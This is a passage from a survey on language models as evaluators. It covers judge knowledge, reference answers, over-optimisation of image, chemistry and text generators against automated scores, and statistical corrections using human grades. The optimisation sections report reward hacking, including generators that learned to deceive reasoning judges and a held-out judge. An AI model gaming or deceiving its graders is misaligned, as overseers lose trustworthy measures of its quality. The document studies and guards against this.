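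*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the questions that each of 11 judges could answer from those it couldn't. It measured their judging by F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. On a broad set of exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 91 for the questions it could answer and 35 for those it couldn't.

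This gap overstates the effect of knowing the answer. Questions that the judge gets wrong tend to be hard for other models too, so more of the answers it grades are wrong, and that alone lowers F1. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has an F1 of 92 if nine in ten answers are right, but 42 if only two in ten are. Lin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to this difference in the share of right answers. They also found that the judges called answers correct 11 to 22 percentage points too often, so the judges have more wrong answers to accept when the questions are harder.

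A judge that can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it. In *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025), judges chose the wrong answer for 15–35% of the problems they could solve themselves. Requiring the judge to write its own solution first can reduce these errors, but it doesn't help when that solution contains the same mistake as the generator's.

### Giving the judge the answer

A reference answer gives the judge the kind of information that Soboroff's exception requires. When Sun and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, every judge's accuracy rose to about 95%, regardless of how well it could solve the problems itself. This is strong evidence that missing knowledge caused many of the errors, at least on questions with a definite answer.

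The remaining errors may be of a different kind, in which the judge rejects correct answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a model to grade GPT-4o's answers to questions about legislation against official answers, then compared the judge's verdicts with the verdicts of two of the paper's authors. The judge accepted only 3% of the answers they considered wrong, but it rejected 15% of the answers they considered right. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the official one.

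A judge given a reference can also reject a correct answer that the reference omits. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges can't remove this error if they all rely on the same incomplete reference. Where many answers are acceptable, as in retrosynthesis, supplying a reference can therefore bring back the false fails that led researchers to use a model judge.

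### Specialist fields

Reference answers are hardest to supply in fields where good advice depends on the client. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 requests in each field. Model judges agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64%. If both answers were equally likely to win, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.36 and 0.28.

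These results are for models from 2024 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa of 0.75 in the psychosis study is much higher, but that study used narrow questions about safety, whereas Szymanski and colleagues asked which answer was better overall. Reese and colleagues mention an earlier mental-health evaluation, with broad criteria and a ten-point scale, in which models and people agreed very little. The clearer questions may therefore explain as much of the improvement as the newer model.

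Results in law are mixed too. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that a model's grades for answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the examining committee's. GPT-5.4-mini passed the *BenGER* test on one set of solutions and failed it on the other. Repeating the dietetics and psychology comparisons with a current judge, using the same requests and instructions, would show how much of the earlier disagreement came from the models used then.

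## What happens when outputs are optimised for the judge's score

Developers who can score outputs cheaply usually want to use the scores to select outputs or train their generator. The argument for replacing human graders rests on the assumption that nobody has done this. Evaluators measure a judge's error rates on outputs that were not optimised for its score. Optimisation favours outputs that the judge overrates, so these become more common and the measured error rates no longer apply.

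### Random errors and rare errors

In the simplest case, an output's score $S$ is its quality $Q$ plus an independent error $E$, and both are normal with mean zero. A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, then gives the expected quality of an output with score $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

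If quality and error have equal variances, an output that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. If the error variance is four times the quality variance, the expected quality is 0.4. The judge is unbiased in both cases, because its errors average zero over all outputs, but an output is more likely to score highly if the judge overrated it.

Selection still helps here. If both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8. The score exaggerates the improvement, but choosing from more candidates never lowers the expected quality.

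Quality can fall if a few of the judge's errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, with a quality of −3, but the judge gives it a score of 10. The other outputs follow the equal-variance case, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring candidate.

| Number of candidates | Average score of the chosen output | Average quality of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
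| 100 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −1.1 |

A test sample of 100 ordinary outputs has a 90% chance of containing none of the bad ones. The judge could therefore do well in a careful test and still choose badly from 1,000 candidates.

### Selection, training and a field's habits

Selecting among finished outputs can only pick something the generator already produces, so a rare error matters only when a developer draws many candidates. Selecting from a few candidates often works well. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that keeping the best of several responses, or revising a response using a judge's comments, consistently improved results on open-ended tasks.

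When a generator is trained on the judge's score, each output the judge overrates makes similar outputs more likely. The next round of training starts from this changed generator, so the effect can compound. A scoring error that affected one output in 1,000 at the start can end up affecting most outputs.

A research field can also adapt to a metric without anyone training on it. Researchers keep the designs and settings that improve the score and publish the results that beat earlier ones. This effect is hard to measure because the same habits also select for real improvements.

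### Training image generators on FID

FID is a good test case because researchers had long used it to compare image generators but had rarely been able to train on it. Calculating FID takes tens of thousands of images, while one training step handles about a thousand. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) solved this by keeping running averages of the statistics that FID needs. At each step, they generated 1,024 images, updated the averages, calculated FID from those averages, and adjusted the generator using only the new images. They always started from a generator that other researchers had already trained.

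The same method works with features from networks other than Inception. To compare the results, the researchers introduced FDr6, which averages over six networks. For each network $i$, it divides the generated images' Fréchet distance from the ImageNet training photographs by the same distance for real photographs held back for validation:

$$\mathrm{FDr}^6=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}.$$

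The validation photographs score exactly 1, and lower is better. The six networks are Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. The table shows results for pMF-B, a small generator that produces an image in one step. None of its versions trained on CLIP, so the last column is a separate check.

| Version of the generator | FID | FDr6 | Ratio for CLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
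| Trained on FID | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| Trained on SigLIP2 features | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| Trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on FID cut FID by three-quarters but lowered FDr6 by only a fifth. The version trained on SigLIP2 features had a much worse FID than the original generator but less than half its FDr6. More than half of the improvement in FDr6 came from the SigLIP2 ratio, which the training directly optimised. The CLIP ratio also fell by more than half, so the gain wasn't confined to SigLIP2 features. But CLIP and SigLIP2 both learned by matching images with text, so they may miss some of the same faults.

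Optimising FID was not harmful in this case. The FID-trained version of pMF-B scored better than the original on all six networks, and Yang, Geng and colleagues also judged its images better. They thought versions trained on newer features produced even better images, with more convincing object structure.

The results were worse for JiT, a family of generators that normally refine an image over many steps. The researchers trained JiT models to produce an image in one step. When FID was the only target, the smallest model's FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, but its FDr6 worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. FDr6 also worsened for the two larger models. The switch to a single step can't fully explain this, because one-step versions trained on three sets of features had a lower FDr6 than the originals. In a stress test on pMF-B, the researchers optimised the Inception-based scores much more aggressively.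 The resulting FID of 2.09 was still better than the original model's, but FDr6 reached 50.66 and the images had unnatural colours and obvious flaws.

### Generated images that score better than photographs

FID measures distance from the training photographs, and real validation photographs score 1.68. Several recent generators score lower without training on FID. BAR-L, for example, scores 1.01. Taken literally, this means its images resemble the training photographs more closely than the validation photographs do. On FDr6, BAR-L scores 3.57, while the validation photographs score 1.

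Yang, Geng and colleagues therefore asked people to compare images. Each participant saw two unlabelled grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or declared a tie. The researchers randomised which grid was on the left and counted a tie as half a win for each. After discarding invalid responses, they had 2,929 votes from 17 people. Some trials compared a generator before and after the extra training, using the same random starting noise. Others compared a generator's images with validation photographs.

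Participants preferred the newly trained version in all three families of generators. They also preferred real photographs to images from the best generator tested, a large version of pMF, even though its FID of 0.77 was less than half the photographs' 1.68. FID therefore ranked the generated and real images in the wrong order.

The newly trained generators in the study were all trained on three sets of features, so the study doesn't show how people would judge a generator trained with FID alone. People also didn't directly compare the version with an FID of 0.81 with the one at 7.71. The evidence that the 7.71 version looks better comes from FDr6 and the researchers' own inspection. The study had only 17 participants, so the votes also reflect the tastes of a small group.

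The researchers don't present FDr6 as a replacement for human evaluation. Its value depends on which networks it includes. Like FID, it compares only means and covariances, the limitation that let unrecognisable images score well. The researchers doubt that six networks capture everything people notice, and they ran the human study partly to check that their broader metric wasn't just as easy to exploit.

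Other researchers have begun to use FDr6. *FeaTok* (Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure of quality for generators that build images from discrete codes. Some versions learn those codes by reconstructing DINOv2 or SigLIP2 features, which FDr6 also uses. This overlap probably doesn't explain the main result, because the best version used DINOv3, which isn't one of the six networks in FDr6. That version also beat the earlier BAR-L on CLIP features, with a ratio of 4.62 against 7.26. But DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, and as more generators learn from networks like these, FDr6 will become a less independent test.

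### Training a retrosynthesis model on a reaction predictor

In chemistry, *Diverse and Feasible Retrosynthesis using GFlowNets* (Gaiński, Koziarski and colleagues, 2024) describes RetroGFN, a model trained to propose reactions that would pass a forward model's check. RetroGFN uses a GFlowNet, a training method that aims to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, which encourages many good suggestions instead of one. The reward was high when a suggestion passed the check, and the final evaluation used round-trip accuracy.

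RetroGFN did especially well on long lists. With 50 suggestions per product, its round-trip accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 54.3% for LocalRetro, the best of the nine other models. Its first suggestion matched the recorded reaction only 49.2% of the time, while the best model's did so 56.0% of the time. On 190 hard molecules that needed whole routes, it did only moderately well, and models with better exact-match scores beat it. Gaiński and colleagues attribute this to how it ranks its suggestions.

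The forward model used in training and the one used as the judge both began as the same pretrained network, Chemformer. The researchers then trained the first on the training reactions from a standard dataset, and the judge on those reactions plus the test reactions. The judge had therefore been trained on the recorded answers to the test, but it had no extra source of information about most of RetroGFN's unrecorded suggestions.

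Another experiment in the paper indicates how closely the two models agree. The researchers discarded any suggestions from existing generators that the training model rejected. For LocalRetro, this raised the judge's pass rate from 93.0% to 96.6% on first suggestions and from 79.3% to 90.3% on the first ten. But it also removed some reactions that chemists had carried out, so the share of products whose recorded reaction appeared among the first ten fell from 91.0% to 83.2%.

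Gaiński and colleagues acknowledge that using such similar models could look like an unfair advantage, but reply that every generator had access to the same training reactions and that optimising an established metric is reasonable. This is a fair defence of RetroGFN's place in the ranking, but it doesn't show that the extra passing suggestions would work in a laboratory, because RetroGFN may have learned to propose reactions that both forward models wrongly accept.

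The paper also reports that the judge rejected at least 90% of artificial reactions designed to be infeasible. However, nobody had selected those reactions for passing the judge or trained a model to produce them for that purpose, so the judge's error rate may be higher on RetroGFN's suggestions. A forward model with a different design and different training data would be a better judge. Lan and colleagues also trained a generator on a forward model's feedback, and they had chemists rank some of its suggestions, which adds evidence from outside the training loop.

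### The rise and fall of true reward

The classic measurements of over-optimisation come from text. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes as a generator is optimised for the reward model's score, but collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much. Instead, they used a large reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised generators for the smaller models' scores and tracked the large model's score as the "true" reward.

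At first both scores rose. Then the true reward peaked and fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. For selection among $n$ candidates, the gain in true reward followed

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's ordinary ones. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how quickly selection pays off at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the judge's errors take over. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance. Selection moves along this curve slowly, because going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 raises $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2. When the generator trained on the score, the curve had a similar shape, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

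Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, since they would only slow the improvement. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or depend on the outputs.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Penalising the generator for moving away from its original behaviour worked no better than stopping the training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since added the amount of comparison data to the formula, and the new version fits new experiments closely. The standard was again a large reward model, so these studies measure how one model's preferences diverge from another's, and people might notice a decline at a different point.

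### Training on language-model graders

Many developers now replace the reward model with a language model that judges answers against a rubric. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as satisfied. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model this way on medical and science questions. The training judge was either the cheap, relatively weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training.

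Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria. An evaluator who relied on that figure would not have expected most of the later gains to be false. GPT-4o-mini usually erred by crediting a criterion that the answer only partly met, assuming something the answer never stated, or accepting a general mention of the topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

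A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, three judge models using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so longer answers had more ways to earn credit than to lose it. No people graded this comparison, and current judges tend to penalise padding, which may exaggerate the preference for the original. But the number of incorrect claims also increased during training, which is harder to attribute to the judges' stylistic preferences.

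*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the separate judge. On medical questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

Their remedy is to ignore a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the score. With about half the criteria ignored, the final science score was near 53% instead of 46%. The peak was still much higher, at 69.8% with this method and 67.5% without it. Stopping at the right time would therefore have helped more than this method did. Finding that time requires a second judge, however, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini.

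Improving the rubric can delay the decline too. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), models trained on initial rubrics peaked early and then quickly got worse. Models trained on rubrics refined by comparing good and varied answers kept their scores high for much longer.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that raised a judge's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by exploiting its sensitivity to certain words, without a matching gain in precision. The researchers also tried to improve a judge of code quality against 54 expert-labelled examples. Four rounds of rubric changes did not help, but requiring the judge to give its reasons before the score raised exact agreement by 9.3 percentage points.

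A judge can also become useless without being misled. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a small language model gave an average score of 0.990 out of 1 during training. Almost every output scored near the maximum, so the scores could no longer separate better outputs from worse ones.

### Held-out judges, panels and human checks

A held-out judge takes no part in selecting outputs or training the generator. The held-out judge was CLIP in the image experiments and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the rubric experiments. If the training judge's score rises while the held-out judge's falls, the generator is probably exploiting an error in the training judge. A constant bias in either judge couldn't produce that pattern, but a held-out judge whose errors change with the outputs could.

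When both scores rise, the evidence about the outputs' quality is much weaker. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b and then trained generators on the small judges' scores. The score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell when the small judges answered immediately, as in the earlier studies, but stayed high when they reasoned first. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the generators trained with reasoning judges had learned to deceive the judges.

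The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the experiment. The generator was a modified Llama model with eight billion parameters, yet GPT-4.1 preferred its outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. This placed the generator above far more capable models. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so they may share more weaknesses than judges from different companies would. A held-out judge should therefore differ from the training judge as far as possible in developer, design and training data.

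Using several judges makes it harder to exploit an error that only one of them makes. Training pMF-B on three sets of features gave a better CLIP ratio than training on any one of them. The benefit is smaller when judges share errors, as language models often do. Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out that their panel shares errors with the training judges. More judges can't make up for a quality that the rubric omits, unless some of them grade without the rubric.

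Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. They have the generator write answers with the rubric provided, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four main runs, so it could help decide when to stop training. But it tracks how well the generator has learned the rubric and can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

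To test which methods detect exploitation, researchers need to know the judge's error in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed by planting biases in a rubric judge.

Periodic human checks can catch errors that all the model judges share. These checks have to use outputs from the latest version of the generator, because grades collected before training don't measure the errors that training has made common. The sample should include the highest-scoring outputs as well as typical ones, and graders should be free to report faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

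Frequent checks by experts take a lot of time. Specialists needed an hour or more per comparison on GDPval, and at that rate ten checks of 100 comparisons each would take at least 1,000 hours. A developer could use a held-out judge to monitor every stage and have people grade only the few versions under serious consideration. Choosing the version with the best human grades is also a form of selection, so those grades will tend to overstate its quality, and an unbiased final estimate needs new grades on new outputs.

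## Correcting a model judge with a small number of human grades

Experts who can't grade every output can often grade a few hundred. An evaluator can compare those grades with the judge's verdicts on the same outputs, then use the difference to correct the judge's average over thousands of outputs that no person has read. The goal is usually to estimate the true pass rate, the share of a generator's outputs that people would accept.

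### From the observed pass rate to the true one

Let $p$ be the true pass rate, $a$ the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and $b$ the share of bad outputs that it catches. Good outputs contribute $ap$ to the judge's pass rate. Bad outputs make up $1-p$ of the total, and the judge lets through a share $1-b$ of them. The observed pass rate $r$ and the true rate are therefore related by

$$r=ap+(1-b)(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{r+b-1}{a+b-1}.$$

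Suppose a judge passes 80% of a generator's outputs, and a comparison with human grades shows that it passes 95% of good outputs and fails 60% of bad ones. The true pass rate is then $(0.80-0.40)/(0.95-0.40)$, or about 73%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

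The observed rate can be too high or too low, depending on the true rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The judge in the example overstates any true rate below 89% and understates any above it. It understates high rates because a very good generator produces few bad outputs for the judge to pass by mistake and many good ones for it to wrongly reject.

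The denominator, $a+b-1$, is called Youden's $J$. It measures how far the observed rate moves when the true rate changes. With $a=0.96$ and $b=0.25$, roughly the figures for the lenient judges of programming feedback, $J$ is only 0.21. True rates of 50% and 70% then appear as 85.5% and 89.7%, so a 20-point improvement looks like about four points. The formula reverses this compression, but it turns a one-point error in the observed rate into an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate.

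The estimate is uncertain because $a$ and $b$ come from limited human grades. If the judge scores $n$ outputs, and people grade a separate sample containing $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(a+b-1)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,b(1-b)}{m_0}+\frac{p^2\,a(1-a)}{m_1}\right].$$

Adding model verdicts shrinks only the first term. Lee and colleagues give an example with $a=0.9$, $b=0.7$ and an observed rate of 30%, in which about 200 human grades produce a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide. This case is unusually favourable because the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. At an observed rate of 50%, their method gives an interval about 21 points wide with the same 200 grades.

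Rare outcomes are especially hard to estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs taken from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The judge had correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so it would be expected to label about 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were. If it labelled 5% of pairs similar, the corrected estimate would be 2.2%. One more mistake among the 94 dissimilar pairs would have lowered that estimate to 0.9%.

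An observed pass rate below $1-b$ gives a negative estimate of the true pass rate. This can happen by chance, but a large shortfall means that the error rates have changed. The reaction predictor tested by Liu and colleagues passed 48% of infeasible routes. If it passed only 30% of the routes to a new set of molecules, even a true pass rate of zero could not explain the result unless the predictor had become stricter.

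### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average without estimating the two error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's average over a large set of outputs, then add the average difference between the human and model verdicts on a random sample that both have graded:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j).$$

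Here $f$ is the judge's verdict and $y$ is the human verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. $N$ is the size of the large set and $n$ is the size of the shared sample. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. On a shared sample of 200, people pass 70% and the judge passes 79%. The average of $y-f$ is $-0.09$, so the estimated human pass rate is $0.80-0.09=0.71$.

If both sets are random samples of the same outputs, this estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. Its variance is

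$$\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N},$$

where $\sigma^2_{y-f}$ is the variance of the differences and $\sigma^2_f$ that of the judge's verdicts. Human grades alone would have a variance of $\sigma^2_y/n$. When $N$ is large, the judge therefore helps if the differences vary less than the human grades do. On a numerical scale, a judge that always scored exactly one point too high would be as useful as a perfect one.

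A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight $\lambda$, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. The estimate is then the human average plus $\lambda$ times the difference between the judge's two averages, here $0.80-0.79$. The judge has no influence at $\lambda=0$, and $\lambda=1$ gives the original method.

To compare the methods, suppose the judge passed 133 of the 140 shared outputs that people accepted and 25 of the 60 they rejected.

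| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 80.0% | ±0.8 points |
| Human grades alone | 70.0% | ±6.4 points |
| Correction by error rates | 71.9% | ±8.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 71.0% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++, with $\lambda$ about 0.66 | 70.7% | ±5.1 points |

The uncorrected rate has by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's bias. Correcting the rate using the judge's error rates is less precise than using the human grades alone, while PPI++ gives a more precise estimate from the same 200 grades.

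### How many human grades a judge can save

When the judge has scored far more outputs than people have, PPI++ reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between human and model verdicts. The same precision then takes that fraction fewer human grades. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.36, so 128 human grades with the judge's help give about the same precision as 200 without it.

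High agreement doesn't guarantee a large saving. The table applies the formula to four judges from earlier sections, two of them invented.

| Judge | Agreement with the human standard | Human grades saved |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, half the outputs good | 85% | 49% |
| Invented, 90% of the outputs good | 85% | 3% |
| Reaction predictor checking routes | 78% | 28% |
| Lenient judge of programming feedback | 91% | 6% |

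The lenient judge has the highest agreement only because so little of the feedback is invalid.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes choosing automatic metrics by this saving. The paper studies comparisons between translation systems, so it uses the correlation between differences in human scores and differences in metric scores. If people score one system's translation of a sentence much higher than the other's, a useful metric should too. Even a metric that consistently scored the worse translation higher would save grades, because $\lambda$ can be negative.

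The method was tested on six collections of human-graded translations by repeatedly hiding most of the grades. Intervals based only on GEMBA, a language-model judge, should have contained the true difference 95% of the time but did so only about 30%. The prediction-powered intervals stayed close to 95% and were narrower than those from human grades alone.

People should grade both systems' translations of the same sentences. Using different sentences for each system roughly doubled or more than doubled the variance on the three collections from 2022, but added only 11–12% on the two from 2023. With few human grades, the standard significance test can also produce too many false positives. Gao, Sicilia and Shi propose a permutation test that was more reliable in their simulations, but it assumes the differences are distributed symmetrically.

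Correcting by error rates is harder to justify when people can grade a random sample of the outputs being scored. Even with unlimited model verdicts, the corrected estimate has $(1-\rho^2)/\rho^2$ times the variance of an estimate from the human grades alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and human grades. The correction therefore helps only if $\rho^2$ exceeds one half. If half the outputs are good, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad ones must be right at least 85% of the time to meet this condition. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human grades alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

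### Reusing grades for another generator

The main advantage of correcting by error rates is that the human grades can come from a batch with a different share of good outputs than the batch being scored. Suppose the judge with 200 shared grades scores a generator whose true pass rate is 50%, and its error rates stay the same, so it passes 68.3% of the outputs. Subtracting the old difference of nine points gives 59.3%, while the error-rate formula gives the correct 50%.

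But error rates often do depend on the generator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the effect on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
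|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates, one set of grades for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error rates, separate grades for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate grades for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the grades made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. Youden's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but even its interval missed the true value.

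In mathematics, the difference in $J$ between the two models was not statistically significant. Their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the estimate made with shared grades placed Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting $a$, $b$ and $J$ for each generator, with intervals. This requires human grades for each generator, which removes much of the saving from reusing them.

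### The factor-of-two limit

A weak judge limits how much any statistical method can reduce the need for human grades. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) assume that all verdicts are pass or fail, that people grade a random sample, that the estimate must be unbiased, and that the method has no information about which questions the judge tends to get wrong. Under these conditions, no method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. Even with unlimited model verdicts, $n$ human grades are worth at most $n/(1-\rho^2)$ human grades used alone.

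Dorner and colleagues' main result covers a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. They prove that if the judge agrees with the human standard at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are good, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. Such a judge can at best double the value of the human grades.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 outputs are good and the judge is wrong about ten. The judge is most useful if it catches all ten bad outputs and its errors are all good outputs that it rejects. Even then, only half of the rejected outputs are bad, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 100 human grades combined with the judge's grades give an estimate as precise as 180 human grades alone. If the judge instead misses five bad outputs and rejects five good ones, $\rho^2$ falls to 0.20 and the 100 human grades are equivalent to about 125. A judge that passes everything also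 makes ten errors, but it doesn't reduce the number of human grades needed.

The measured gains were mostly smaller than the limit. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the factor approached two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts helped a little, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPI++ in that case.

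The limit doesn't apply when the judge is clearly more accurate than the generator. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the maximum factor rises from two to four. The judge can be more accurate when the generator is weak, when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. A reference answer can also give the judge this advantage. Dividing the outputs into groups and sampling from each might also help, but in tests on leading models this rarely gained more than a factor of two over ordinary sampling from the same groups.

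### Sending uncertain cases to people

A judge that is unreliable overall may still be reliable on easy cases. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) accept a verdict only when the judge's confidence exceeds a threshold, which they set using about 500 human-labelled comparisons. They start with a very strict threshold and gradually relax it. At each step they calculate an upper limit on how often people disagree with the accepted verdicts, and they stop before this limit exceeds the permitted rate. For example, if people disagree with 20 of 200 accepted verdicts, the measured rate is 10% but the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold would meet a target of 85% agreement but not 90%.

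The confidence estimate determines how many cases the judge can keep. Models tended to overestimate how often people would agree with them, so Jung and colleagues prompted each judge several times, using examples of a different person's preferences each time. Confidence was low if these simulated people disagreed.

Three judges worked in sequence. Mistral 7B decided the comparisons where its confidence was high and passed the rest to GPT-3.5, which passed its own uncertain cases to GPT-4. With a target of 85% agreement with people on Chatbot Arena, the three judges together decided 63% of the comparisons. They met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the 90% the method guarantees. GPT-4 alone, judging every comparison, agreed with people only about 78% of the time.

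The system leaves the remaining 37% undecided, so an evaluator who needs a verdict on every case must have people grade them. Human graders also disagreed more on the undecided cases, so each may need several graders. Leaving these cases out could distort a comparison between generators, as Dorner and colleagues warn, because one generator may produce more difficult cases than another.

The guarantee covers how often people agree with the accepted verdicts, not the direction of the errors. If 15% of those verdicts are wrong and all the errors favour the same generator, its win rate over all the comparisons will be about nine points too high, even if people decide the other 37% of comparisons perfectly. If people also graded a random sample of the accepted verdicts, their grades could be used for a prediction-powered correction.

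The guarantee also requires the new comparisons to come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested the method without this condition by setting the thresholds on one group of chatbots and judging another. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time, which is encouraging but doesn't extend the guarantee to every new generator.

### Choosing which outputs people grade

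Evaluators sometimes want to know how well a judge's scores correlate with human ones before they use it. A random sample of ten or twenty outputs can give a very misleading answer. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to choose a more typical sample. The judge and the other models score every output, and the evaluator calculates the average correlation between the judge's scores and those of the other models. The evaluator then draws 20 random samples and picks the one in which this average is closest to its value for the full set. People grade only that sample.

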